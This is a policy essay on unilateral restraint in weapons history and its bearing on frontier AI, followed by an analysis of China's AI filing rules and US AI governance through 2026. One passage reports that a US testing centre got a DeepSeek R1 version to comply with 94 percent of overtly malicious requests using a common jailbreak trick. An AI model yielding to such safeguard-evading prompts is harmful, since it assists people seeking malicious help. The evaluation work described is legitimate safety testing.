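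Historians disagree about why the Soviet Union cheated. One explanation is that a secret programme is worth more when the other side has none. Soviet biologists also had their own reason to promote the programme, because military money could rebuild a science that Stalin's favourite agronomist, Trofim Lysenko, had wrecked. A third explanation comes from Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for their 2012 history. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports their finding that officials increased anthrax production at least partly because they falsely believed the United States was doing the same. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret programme. If so, Soviet leaders did not knowingly exploit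 American restraint, because they did not believe it was real.

### The test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The Soviet Union was the first to hold back on nuclear testing. In March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, it announced that it would stop and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Those two countries completed large test series of their own before stopping, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in the autumn. By early November all three had stopped, as talks on a permanent ban began in Geneva.

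The pause lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but it did not. At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would test again. It started within a day or so and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at about 50 megatons.

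A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been getting ready while their diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to resume atmospheric ones. In March 1962, Kennedy said the Americans had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

It is less clear whether the Soviet Union broke its word. It had promised not to resume before the Western powers did, and France, an American ally, had tested its first bomb in February 1960. The military effect is also disputed. American weapons scientists complained that their laboratories had lost people and momentum, and they worried that Soviet high-altitude tests had produced knowledge useful for missile defence. The United States was caught unprepared and lost some months of atmospheric testing, but it could withstand the loss.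 It had entered the pause having done about twice as many tests as the Soviet Union, and it still had several times as many warheads during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962.

In June 1963 Kennedy held back first, announcing that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Less than two months later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries could detect those tests from a distance. Underground tests remained legal because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and both kept testing underground for decades. France and China never signed and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. The treaty was close to what Fermi and Rabi had suggested in 1949, but it came too late to prevent the development of the hydrogen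 bomb.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its land-based short-range nuclear weapons, including artillery shells. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and take its bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer.

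Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later with a very similar list and added a one-year halt to nuclear testing. In January 1992 Bush and Yeltsin announced further cuts. Together the two sides withdrew many thousands of warheads from service in a few months, whereas a treaty on longer-range weapons, signed in July 1991, had taken nine years to negotiate.

The United States gave up very little. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in Eastern Europe, had dissolved that summer, and Germany had reunited. Many of the American weapons in Europe could reach only countries that were now friendly. Bush also had an urgent reason to act. After a failed coup in Moscow in August, his advisers feared that Soviet warheads would end up with breakaway republics or thieves. Gorbachev shared that fear, and Bush's announcement gave him a reason his generals could accept for ordering the warheads back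 to Russia.

The dispute is over how completely Moscow kept its side. The pledges were political promises with no inspections, and nobody outside Russia knows how many warheads it destroyed. American officials later accused Russia of not fulfilling its pledges on land-based weapons. By common estimates, Russia still has between one and two thousand short-range warheads, while the United States has about 200. Even a partial withdrawal made the warheads much safer during the Soviet collapse, which was Bush's main goal.

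### Drones and satellites

The United States has also limited what it sells. The danger is that the technology spreads anyway and competitors gain the customers, money and influence.

Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement among supplier countries, members should almost never export a missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The Reaper, the main American armed drone, falls under this rule. For years the United States sold armed Reapers only to a few close allies and turned down Jordan, the United Arab Emirates and others. China is not a member. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, China delivered 282 combat drones to 17 countries in the decade to 2022, while the United States delivered 12, all to Britain and France.

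Those figures may overstate how much the American limits helped China. Several of the refused customers bought Chinese drones, so the United States did lose some sales. But Chinese drones sold for a fraction of the Reaper's price and came with fewer conditions, and Washington would have refused some of the buyers for other reasons, such as their human rights records. Some buyers were also disappointed with the Chinese drones. Jordan put its own up for sale in 2019, and the Pentagon's inspector general reported that year that only one of Iraq's was fully ready to fly. Turkey, which had also failed to get armed drones from Washington, built its own and became a leading exporter. Its best-known model is too small to fall under the strictest rule, so American restraint on large drones does not fully explain that success. The first Trump administration loosened the policy in 2018 and again in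 2020.

The satellite case began as *denial*. After a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed in 1996, investigators concluded that American companies had helped Chinese engineers understand the failure, help that could also improve China's missiles. Congress responded by treating commercial satellites as weapons from 1999. Exporters needed a State Department licence even for parts, and China could no longer launch satellites containing those parts.

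American manufacturers quickly lost market share. Their trade association put it at 73 percent of the world market in 1995 and 25 percent in 2005. European competitors gained most. One of them, now called Thales Alenia Space, advertised satellites free of American parts, which Chinese rockets could launch. That is good evidence that the rule drove customers away, since nobody would otherwise have paid to replace American parts. But demand for satellites had also collapsed after the telecommunications bubble burst in 2000, and European companies had been catching up before the rule changed. The market share figures also come from an association that wanted the rule repealed, and a few large orders can change shares a great deal from year to year. Congress allowed the rule to be relaxed in 2013 for most countries, though not for China. People now have much the same argument about chip export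 controls.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | What the rival did | Value of what was at stake | Could others see cheating? | Substitute or lead | Did the rival want a way out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb (restraint rejected) | Built its own | High | Tests yes, research no | Many more atomic bombs | Probably not |
| Biological weapons | Signed a ban and cheated | Low for a nuclear power | Hardly | Nuclear weapons | No |
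| Test moratorium | Kept it for almost three years, then resumed | High | Large tests yes, preparations no | More tests and warheads | Partly |
| Withdrawals of 1991 | Followed within days | Low | Hardly | Other nuclear and conventional forces | Yes |
| Drones and satellites | Sold its own | High for buyers | Yes | None that buyers wanted | No, it gained from selling |

People debating unilateral restraint often treat whether the rival will follow and how much holding back hurts if the rival does not as one question. In these cases, the two answers depended on different things.

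Whether the rival followed depended mostly on what it wanted. Gorbachev needed to bring his warheads home, while the Soviet leaders of 1971 did not want to give up germ weapons. Cheating would have been hard to detect in both cases. The ability to detect cheating did not help with drones, because China had made no promise and sold them openly. But it did affect which limits rivals could put in a treaty and keep. The 1963 test ban covered only the tests that each side could detect, and it has lasted.

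How much a country lost by holding back depended on how useful the weapon was and what else the country had. The United States could withstand Soviet cheating on germ weapons because it had a nuclear arsenal, and it could withstand a surprise in 1961 because it was ahead. York's argument about the hydrogen bomb also relies on America's large stock of atomic bombs. The drone and satellite makers lost sales because they had nothing else to offer the customers they turned away.

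Five cases that differ from one another in several ways cannot prove a rule, but they are evidence against the claim that a rival always exploits restraint and against the hope that a good example is enough. Restraint also failed to reassure when the rival did not believe in it. Nixon publicly closed down a weapons programme, and Soviet officials still thought it continued. In a stag hunt, where each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do so, a country that wants its restraint matched therefore has to make that restraint easy to check.

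By these standards, frontier AI is a hard case for restraint. It is useful to almost everyone, the American lead is only about six months, and the United States has no obvious substitute for it. It has more in common with the hydrogen bomb and the drone than with germ weapons or the nuclear artillery shells of 1991.

### Is restraint rare?

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on law and AI, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that states do not always build a powerful technology once they can. Governments have considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a plan to scatter radioactive material over an enemy. Teller's proposed ten-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases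 of delay or restraint, though many still need proper study.

Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons states built and forget the plans that were never carried out. Secret programmes that ended early may have left no public record. People also tend to assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

It is also easy to overestimate restraint. Some of the technologies on such a list failed because they were useless or too expensive, or because officials quarrelled. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars after 1900 partly to a belief that petrol engines were more masculine, but electric cars' heavy batteries and short range are a simpler explanation. The list also includes the Soviet computer network, which rival ministries blocked for reasons unrelated to caution. And even 160 cases of restraint cannot show how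 common it is without a count of the times that states were tempted and went ahead.

Secrecy can also make restraint look more successful than it was. In 1985 a scholar listing cases of restraint that a rival matched would probably have included biological weapons, because few outsiders knew that the Soviet programme had grown. Some cases now counted as successes may be wrong for the same reason.

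The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases in which someone expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. Giving up a useless weapon does not count, and neither does Bush's 1991 withdrawal if his main motive was to protect Americans from stray warheads.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three cases. The largest is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. It might be worth one to ten trillion dollars a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet climate scientists and activists have largely prevented even small experiments. Opposition and safety rules made nuclear power plants in the United States about ten times as expensive to build. Drug companies did not deliberately infect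 volunteers to test the first covid vaccines, although doing so might have made the vaccines available more than a month sooner.

In all three cases, social norms were strong enough to hold back something very valuable, especially when regulators enforced them. Limits on use also slowed later development, because engineers had fewer chances to learn how to make the technology cheaper and safer. But AI Impacts cautions that its evidence may be weak, because most of the benefits would have gone to the public and it is unclear whether any company or government was strongly tempted to go ahead. None of the three cases involved a military rival either, so a country that declined to build a nuclear power plant did not have to fear being defeated by a neighbour that built one.

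The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are better evidence about rivals, because a bomb is valuable to the state that owns it. Many of these countries had American protection as a substitute, and Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard to stop. Argentina and Brazil, a rarer example, had competed in nuclear technology for years. After both returned to civilian rule, they opened their plants to each other's inspectors, and in 1991 they created a joint agency to run the inspections. Both governments wanted to end an expensive rivalry, and each could check what the other was doing.

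Restraint under rivalry is therefore more common than the usual accounts of technology races suggest, but most of the good examples come from states that had protection, a lead or a rival that also wanted to stop. Maas warns that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. States dropped some technologies after spending on them for years with no product to sell and no certainty of success, and often one agency controlled the whole project and could cancel it. AI companies, by contrast, earn money from each new model while they develop the next. One company can pause on its own, as some did in 2026, but no single agency in either country owns the technology.

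## Have China's AI rules held back its companies?

China has had binding national rules on AI since March 2022, while the United States still has no federal law specific to AI safety. Chinese companies have since come to within about six months of the American frontier. They should have fallen further behind if rules slow companies as much as American opponents of regulation believe. Whether this counts against the opponents' view depends on what the Chinese rules require in practice, and on what else the state was doing for its companies.

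### Launching a chatbot in China

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which started out policing what people could read online. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public usually has to file it with the CAC twice.

The algorithm filing comes first. It dates from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which decide what users of a news or shopping app see. The company reports who it is, what its algorithm does and how it has assessed the risks. The filing takes up to 40 working days, according to *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?* by AppInChina, an agency that handles such filings. The lawyers interviewed in spring 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a ChinaTalk article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, considered it largely a formality.

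The large-model filing is much harder. The company submits its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions and a security assessment of its model. The compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions says there must be at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The company also needs at least 500 prompts that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. Under the 2024 version of the technical standard, a model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the forbidden prompts but no more than 5 percent of the harmless ones, so a company could not pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

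The company then gives the provincial cyberspace office test accounts, and officials or their contractors test the model before the public can use it. If they dislike its answers, the company trains it further and resubmits it, sometimes several times. Everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected these tests to focus on content. Chatbots must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce obscenity, false information, or calls for subversion or separatism, among other things. Developers must also filter their training data at several stages, on a principle Chinese analysts call "safe in, safe out", as ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* explains.

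Developers have an easier route if their app only calls a model that someone else has already filed. They register the app with the provincial office and tell users which model it runs on. This spares many small companies the fixed costs that drove small app makers out of the European market.

Since September 2025, providers have had to mark AI-generated content with a label that people can notice and a hidden one in the file's data. Much of the stricter enforcement in 2026 concerned labelling, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). The CAC penalised Jianying and Jimeng AI, two popular ByteDance apps for making videos and images (Mills, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, 2026). App stores also do some of the checking. In November 2026, Apple added a page where developers can submit declarations about generative AI in apps for mainland China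 (TechNode, *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China*, 2026).

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 apps, according to a November 2026 notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). At the end of 2025, the number of filed services was 748, including 446 added that year, according to MLex (2026). The CAC cleared about 50 services a month in 2026, up from 37 a month in 2025. It does not publish figures for failed filings. In May 2024, the news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45 percent had completed the filing. However, 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch.

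### How a strict draft became a milder rule

Chinese developers would have faced much tougher rules if the CAC had kept its first draft of the generative AI measures, published in April 2023. The table compares that draft (*Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) with the final text of July 2023 (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, reproduced by AGORA, 2023).

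| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | Unclear whether covered | Exempt unless the public gets the service |
| Accuracy of output | Must be "true and accurate" | "Effective measures" to increase accuracy |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | "Effective measures" to increase them |
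| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Security assessment | All services to the public | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Penalties where other laws set none | Warnings, suspension, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and suspension |

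No developer could have met the draft's standard for training data, since companies train language models on vast amounts of text from the internet. Chinese scholars published proposals to soften it, and Baidu, which had just released its chatbot Ernie to invited users, lobbied quietly for changes, according to a history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, by Sun and Zeng, names Xiaomi, SenseTime and several other companies whose comments seem to have shaped the final version.

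Some of the changes matter less than they appear to. The fines in the draft were at most about $15,000, a negligible amount for a company like Baidu, and penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws still apply. The final text narrowed the duty to undergo a security assessment, but officials have interpreted it so broadly that it covers practically every public chatbot. The exemption for research matters much more, because it lets a company train and test a model internally without filing it.

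The timing of the retreat fits a pattern that the Carnegie history traces back to 2017, in which Chinese leaders tighten control over technology when they feel strong and loosen it when they feel behind. In late 2022 they felt behind because ChatGPT had shown that American companies were ahead, new American chip controls looked like a threat to Chinese AI, and economic growth that year was only 3.1 percent. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan used a phrase common in party circles, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," as the title of an analysis of the new measures.

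### The rules since 2023

China has put off a general AI law. Three groups of legal scholars have drafted one, but articles in state media in April 2026 argued that it was too early for such a law and that it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of the consultancy Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. The government has instead added narrower rules and a growing body of technical standards.

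The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a clause on AI. It promises state support for research and computing infrastructure and calls for ethical standards and better risk monitoring, but it gives developers no specific new duties. An earlier issue of AI Safety in China treats the clause as a signal that policymakers are paying attention to AI.

The AI Safety Governance Framework has more technical content but no legal force. Its second version, from September 2025, contains more than 30 measures, such as ways to return a model to an earlier version (Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*). It could preview standards and perhaps regulations, according to another Carnegie Endowment paper (2025). The third version, from September 2026, extends to AI agents and open-source models. That month, AI Safety in China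 reported that the regulator had flagged the risks of losing control of AI and of using it in biology, which go well beyond censorship.

Other new rules are binding. In April 2026 ten government bodies ordered companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they begin. Rules on AI companions, chatbots that offer a lasting emotional relationship, took effect in July. Providers must remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use and may not offer virtual partners to minors. The December 2025 draft had required a human to take over the conversation if a user seemed suicidal. The final version instead requires providers to give help and contact a guardian or emergency contact. As in 2023, the CAC published a strict draft and then dropped what companies would have found hardest to do, though this time it tightened protections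 for children.

China is also beginning to restrict AI exports. In 2026 the commerce ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu how to limit foreigners' downloads of their model weights (OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*). New export controls followed in October, though AI Safety in China judged that they would not end open-weight releases. A ban on such releases could hurt Chinese companies more than the filing system does, because open models help them attract investment and talent, as Tech Policy Press points out.

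Alongside these restraints, the government promotes AI heavily. Its "AI Plus" programme, announced in August 2025, aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for carrying out the programme across the economy while improving AI laws and ethical standards. The adoption targets don't measure whether the technology is useful, and local officials could meet them as wastefully as they built the idle data centres.

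### The campaign against the platforms

China's most damaging intervention of recent years targeted internet platforms, before ChatGPT existed. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company linked to Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. They later fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it had listed in New York, and destroyed most of the for-profit tutoring industry. The economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021, and the Carnegie history argues that this made the campaign's economic damage seem tolerable.

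Investors lost heavily, with Alibaba's share price falling by about four fifths between October 2020 and October 2022. According to the data company IT Juzi, whose figures the Financial Times published in 2024, the number of start-ups founded in China fell from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. The 2023 figure is probably far too low, because such databases often add young companies only when they raise money. Lockdowns, a property crisis and the withdrawal of American investors also contributed to the fall, so nobody can say how much of it the campaign caused.

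Some of the capital moved into AI. Angela Huyue Zhang, a scholar of Chinese regulation, argued in a 2022 article (cited by Abiri) that the government was using the campaign to push large platforms toward core technologies such as AI and driverless cars. Alibaba's later spending is consistent with this. In February 2025 it promised to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years, nearly 19 times its fine. It also backs Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese model developer.

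But Google, Microsoft and Meta made the same move without a government campaign, because ChatGPT had shown them where they could make money. Alibaba would probably have followed anyway. The campaign may even have delayed China, since its largest technology companies spent 2021 and 2022 dealing with regulators while OpenAI was turning language models into a product. Pekingnology reported that China's premier publicly encouraged the platform companies again in July 2023, the week the final AI measures appeared.

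Much of the damage came from surprise. Ant already had permission to list its shares when regulators changed their minds. AI companies, by contrast, saw a draft of the 2023 measures and got the worst parts changed. For investors, advance notice and a chance to influence a rule may matter more than how strict it is.

### State data and state money

The best evidence that the Chinese state helped its AI companies comes from facial recognition software. In a 2023 article in the Review of Economic Studies, Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman examined companies that sold it to Chinese police forces. A company with a police contract often gets access to surveillance video, which it can use to train its algorithms. It can then use the improved algorithms in products for shops or banks.

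Any government contract brings money and prestige, so a company might release more software afterwards even if it received no useful data. To isolate the effect of data, Beraja and colleagues measured how much video each police force could collect, then compared companies' software releases before and after they won contracts. Companies hired by police forces with many cameras went on to develop substantially more *commercial* software than those hired by forces with few. In a companion study with Andrew Kao, they found that local unrest led governments to buy more facial recognition. The companies that won these contracts innovated more and were more likely to export, and companies without contracts suffered no detectable harm.

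These results are stronger than any that a country ranking can provide, but they are about *promotion*, and about a technology for which the police owned the best training data. Surveillance video is of little use for teaching a model to write or program, and the advantage did not carry over to chatbots. SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk dominated the world market for facial recognition during the platform campaign, yet ChatGPT still took China by surprise, and the leading Chinese language models now come mostly from other companies.

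The state also supplied capital. Chinese governments, most of them local, set up an average of 238 venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and the 2017 national AI plan directed this existing system toward AI. Beraja, Yang, Yuchtman and Wenwei Peng found in 2024 that government funds backed companies with weaker records than those private investors chose, and that these companies then grew faster. Private investors often followed the government's lead. But a company that starts from a low base can grow quickly without becoming important, so the faster growth doesn't show that the funds produced major companies. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, got its money from its founder's hedge fund.

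### What compliance costs

Chinese developers say little in public about how much the rules hold them back. Their silence is only weak evidence that the burden is small, because a company that needs the CAC's approval has good reason not to complain. One employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first review for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked others in the industry what the officials wanted and passed on its second attempt, after a process that took months.

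Baidu's experience gives a rough idea of the longest early delays. It showed Ernie to invited users in March 2023 and opened it to everyone at the end of August, two weeks after the measures took effect. By 4 September, eleven companies had completed their filings and received approval. Baidu's wait of five and a half months is about as long as the whole American lead today, but Baidu lost that time with customers, while its engineers could keep working on the next model. A one-off delay like this sets a company back much less than a rule that slows research.

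The burden falls unevenly and changes what companies do. Bit Wise suggests that some might focus on business customers or launch abroad while they wait for approval at home. When the companion rules took effect in July 2026, Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reported that the operators of Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of the biggest Chinese chatbots, had recently announced that they were suspending their AI agent features. Xinhua does not give their reasons, but "agent" in Chinese apps often covers chat characters designed by users, which the new rules could easily have made risky to offer.

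Filtering political content probably does little harm to a model's skill in mathematics or programming, the abilities that matter most in the race at the frontier. Filtering matters more for products that discuss history, law or current affairs. Developers seem to worry more about chips than about regulation. In a 2024 interview with 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. He was answering a question about funding, though, so regulation may also have held the company back.

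### Lenient, burdensome or good practice?

Zhang, who saw the platform campaign as a push toward AI, thinks China's AI rules are much milder than they look. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that they offer the public little protection and serve mainly to signal to investors and officials that the state supports the industry. This leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. But she warns that because of it, regulators could fall behind the technology, and accidents or even disasters could follow.

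China's courts provide some support for this view. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an image that a user had made with AI, which makes AI tools more valuable to paying users. In 2024 a court in Guangzhou held an AI service liable for copying the Japanese superhero Ultraman, but awarded only 10,000 yuan. In the United States, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. More recently, the Supreme People's Court has said that the provider of a generative AI service is liable for harm only if it is at fault (Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*).

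Zhang's account is less convincing on what companies must do before launching a product. She cites lawyers who say that many companies now only have to register their security assessments instead of obtaining a licence. But Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie researcher, says officials would not accept a filing until they were satisfied with the model. Bit Wise's interviews mostly support Sheehan on public chatbots. The accounts may differ partly because they concern different filings, and because procedures changed from month to month and varied between provinces.

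American companies have had no comparable duty. In The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, Scott Singer, also at Carnegie, says the legal requirements for testing a model before release are "quite different" for OpenAI and Alibaba. The article describes the Chinese rules as another layer of constraint on companies that already lack chips. Lenient enforcement can reduce this handicap, but it cannot turn it into an advantage over competitors that never had to file. Any Chinese edge over American companies would have to come from areas such as copyright and liability. An edge over European companies is more plausible.

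The burden of the rules also depends on whether officials can enforce them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts of the national safety standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly (CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*). One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was considering a thorough review only for high-risk models, because it had too many filings to handle.

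A more favourable reading is that the regulator learned from the early rules. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms contained duties too vague to enforce, such as spreading "positive energy". But according to the Carnegie history, CAC officials gained experience with AI companies through them, and learned which information was useful and which demands were technically feasible. The officials could then reuse the algorithm registry for chatbots. They took three months to go from the first draft of the generative AI measures to the final text, and seven months from a draft on AI companions to rules in force.

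So far the CAC has used its powers mostly to control information, and officials who are skilled at finding forbidden political content are not necessarily good at judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But they already have a legal right to inspect models, a list of who offers them, and a habit of testing them before release, all of which an American regulator would need years to develop. If Chinese leaders decide that dangerous capabilities matter as much as forbidden political content, they can add those capabilities to the existing test.

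### Rules first, and a narrower gap

China regulated AI first, and its companies still came close to the leaders. According to AKE Group's *AI's open weights and closed doors* (2026), independent evaluators ranked Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 third among all model families on several combined tests in July 2026, behind only Anthropic's and OpenAI's best. This is evidence against the view that binding rules must make a country fall behind. Chinese companies had far less compute, so it would be hard to explain how they came so close if China's filing system had done as much harm as halving the speed of their research.

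It does not prove that the rules helped, because nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have done without them. The companies might have caught up sooner. A follower can also copy the leader whatever its own government does, and China has engineers, electricity and state money.

The way Chinese leaders make policy also makes the rules' effect hard to judge. If leaders loosen rules whenever their companies fall behind, the remaining rules will tend to be ones the companies can tolerate, and strict rules will tend to appear when the industry is doing well. Rules and success would then occur together even if every rule slowed companies down. The softening of the 2023 draft is a clear example, and the original version might have had a very different effect.

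The Chinese record is therefore most useful as evidence about rules on public release. Officials test the answers that public chatbots give, but companies may train stronger models and use them for their own research without approval. An American law that required tests before public release would resemble this system, and the Chinese experience suggests that a country could tolerate the burden. A law that capped the compute for training, or made a company wait before using a new model in its own research, would restrict activities that China has left free. The ethics reviews of 2026 do cover Chinese research, but institutions can run the reviews themselves, and the detailed standards are still being written.

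## Has American governance protected the American lead?

No American law requires companies, as Chinese rules do, to let officials test a chatbot before the public can use it. Washington has put far more effort into *denial*, mainly by keeping advanced chips from China, than into rules for developers. If governance has protected the American lead, the chip controls are the most likely reason. Any harm that rules for developers have done to the lead should be visible between Biden's executive order of 2023 and the state laws of 2026.

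### What the rules require of developers

Biden's October 2023 order required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, how they protected the finished model and what their safety tests had found. It gave officials no power to stop a release. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports regular, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump repealed the order in January 2025. His AI Action Plan that July focused on promoting AI, though it also assigned federal testers to look for national security risks in frontier models.

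The House and the Trump administration also tried to stop states from regulating AI. The House passed a ten-year moratorium, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their broadband funding. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law, and New York's governor signed a frontier AI law that same month.

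| Measure | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 to January 2025 | Report large training runs and safety test results to the government |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
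| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Since September 2026 | Internal controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight, all voluntary |

The details of the state laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). New York's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A first violation can cost them up to $1 million, a small sum for such companies. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding when the accord was signed.

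The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a "super intelligence" safety accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The first of its four layers is a set of controls inside each company, which should, among other things, keep models from hacking outside systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent auditor checks again, and a board committee oversees everyone. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated the job as done, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence",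 so the latest chip rules refer to "SI" chips.

### Has any of this slowed a developer?

There is little sign that American governance has protected the American lead. None of the measures in the table makes a company wait for permission, and the leading developers were publishing safety frameworks before California required them to. The federal government has clearly held back models only once, when it briefly banned Mythos 5 and Fable 5. OpenAI lost more time to its own failed training runs and pauses than the ban lasted.

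If Biden's order had seriously burdened American companies, they should have pulled further ahead after Trump repealed it. Estimates of the lead are too rough to rule out a small effect, but nobody reports a large one. Washington has hardly tried restraint, so the American record does not show that restraint would do little harm to the lead.

The state laws may also miss some of the best models. California and New York both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure from Biden's order. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. California also counts training done after the first run, so whether its law covers these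 models depends on how Kaplan counted. Either way, a fixed compute threshold covers less of the frontier as developers learn to do more with the same chips.

### The testing centre and the export bureau

Two offices in the Commerce Department do most of the federal work on AI. One, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025. It has dozens of staff, and in 2024 Congress allowed it up to $10 million, while Britain had started its own testing body with £100 million. CAISI cannot require developers to give it access to a model, so it depends on agreements with them or on models that anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic signed such agreements in August 2024.

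CAISI can still produce information a government would want. It found that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. Comparable American models complied with 8 percent.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has much stronger legal powers. It can require licences for products made abroad with American technology, put foreign companies on a blacklist called the Entity List, and fine violators. Under a 2018 law it can also change its rules without asking for public comment first.

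The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has modest resources for its task. In 2025 it had fewer than 600 employees and about $191 million to control exports of every American product with both civilian and military uses, from chips to chemicals. One export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, a region through which many smuggled chips pass. Congress raised the bureau's budget by nearly a quarter for 2026.

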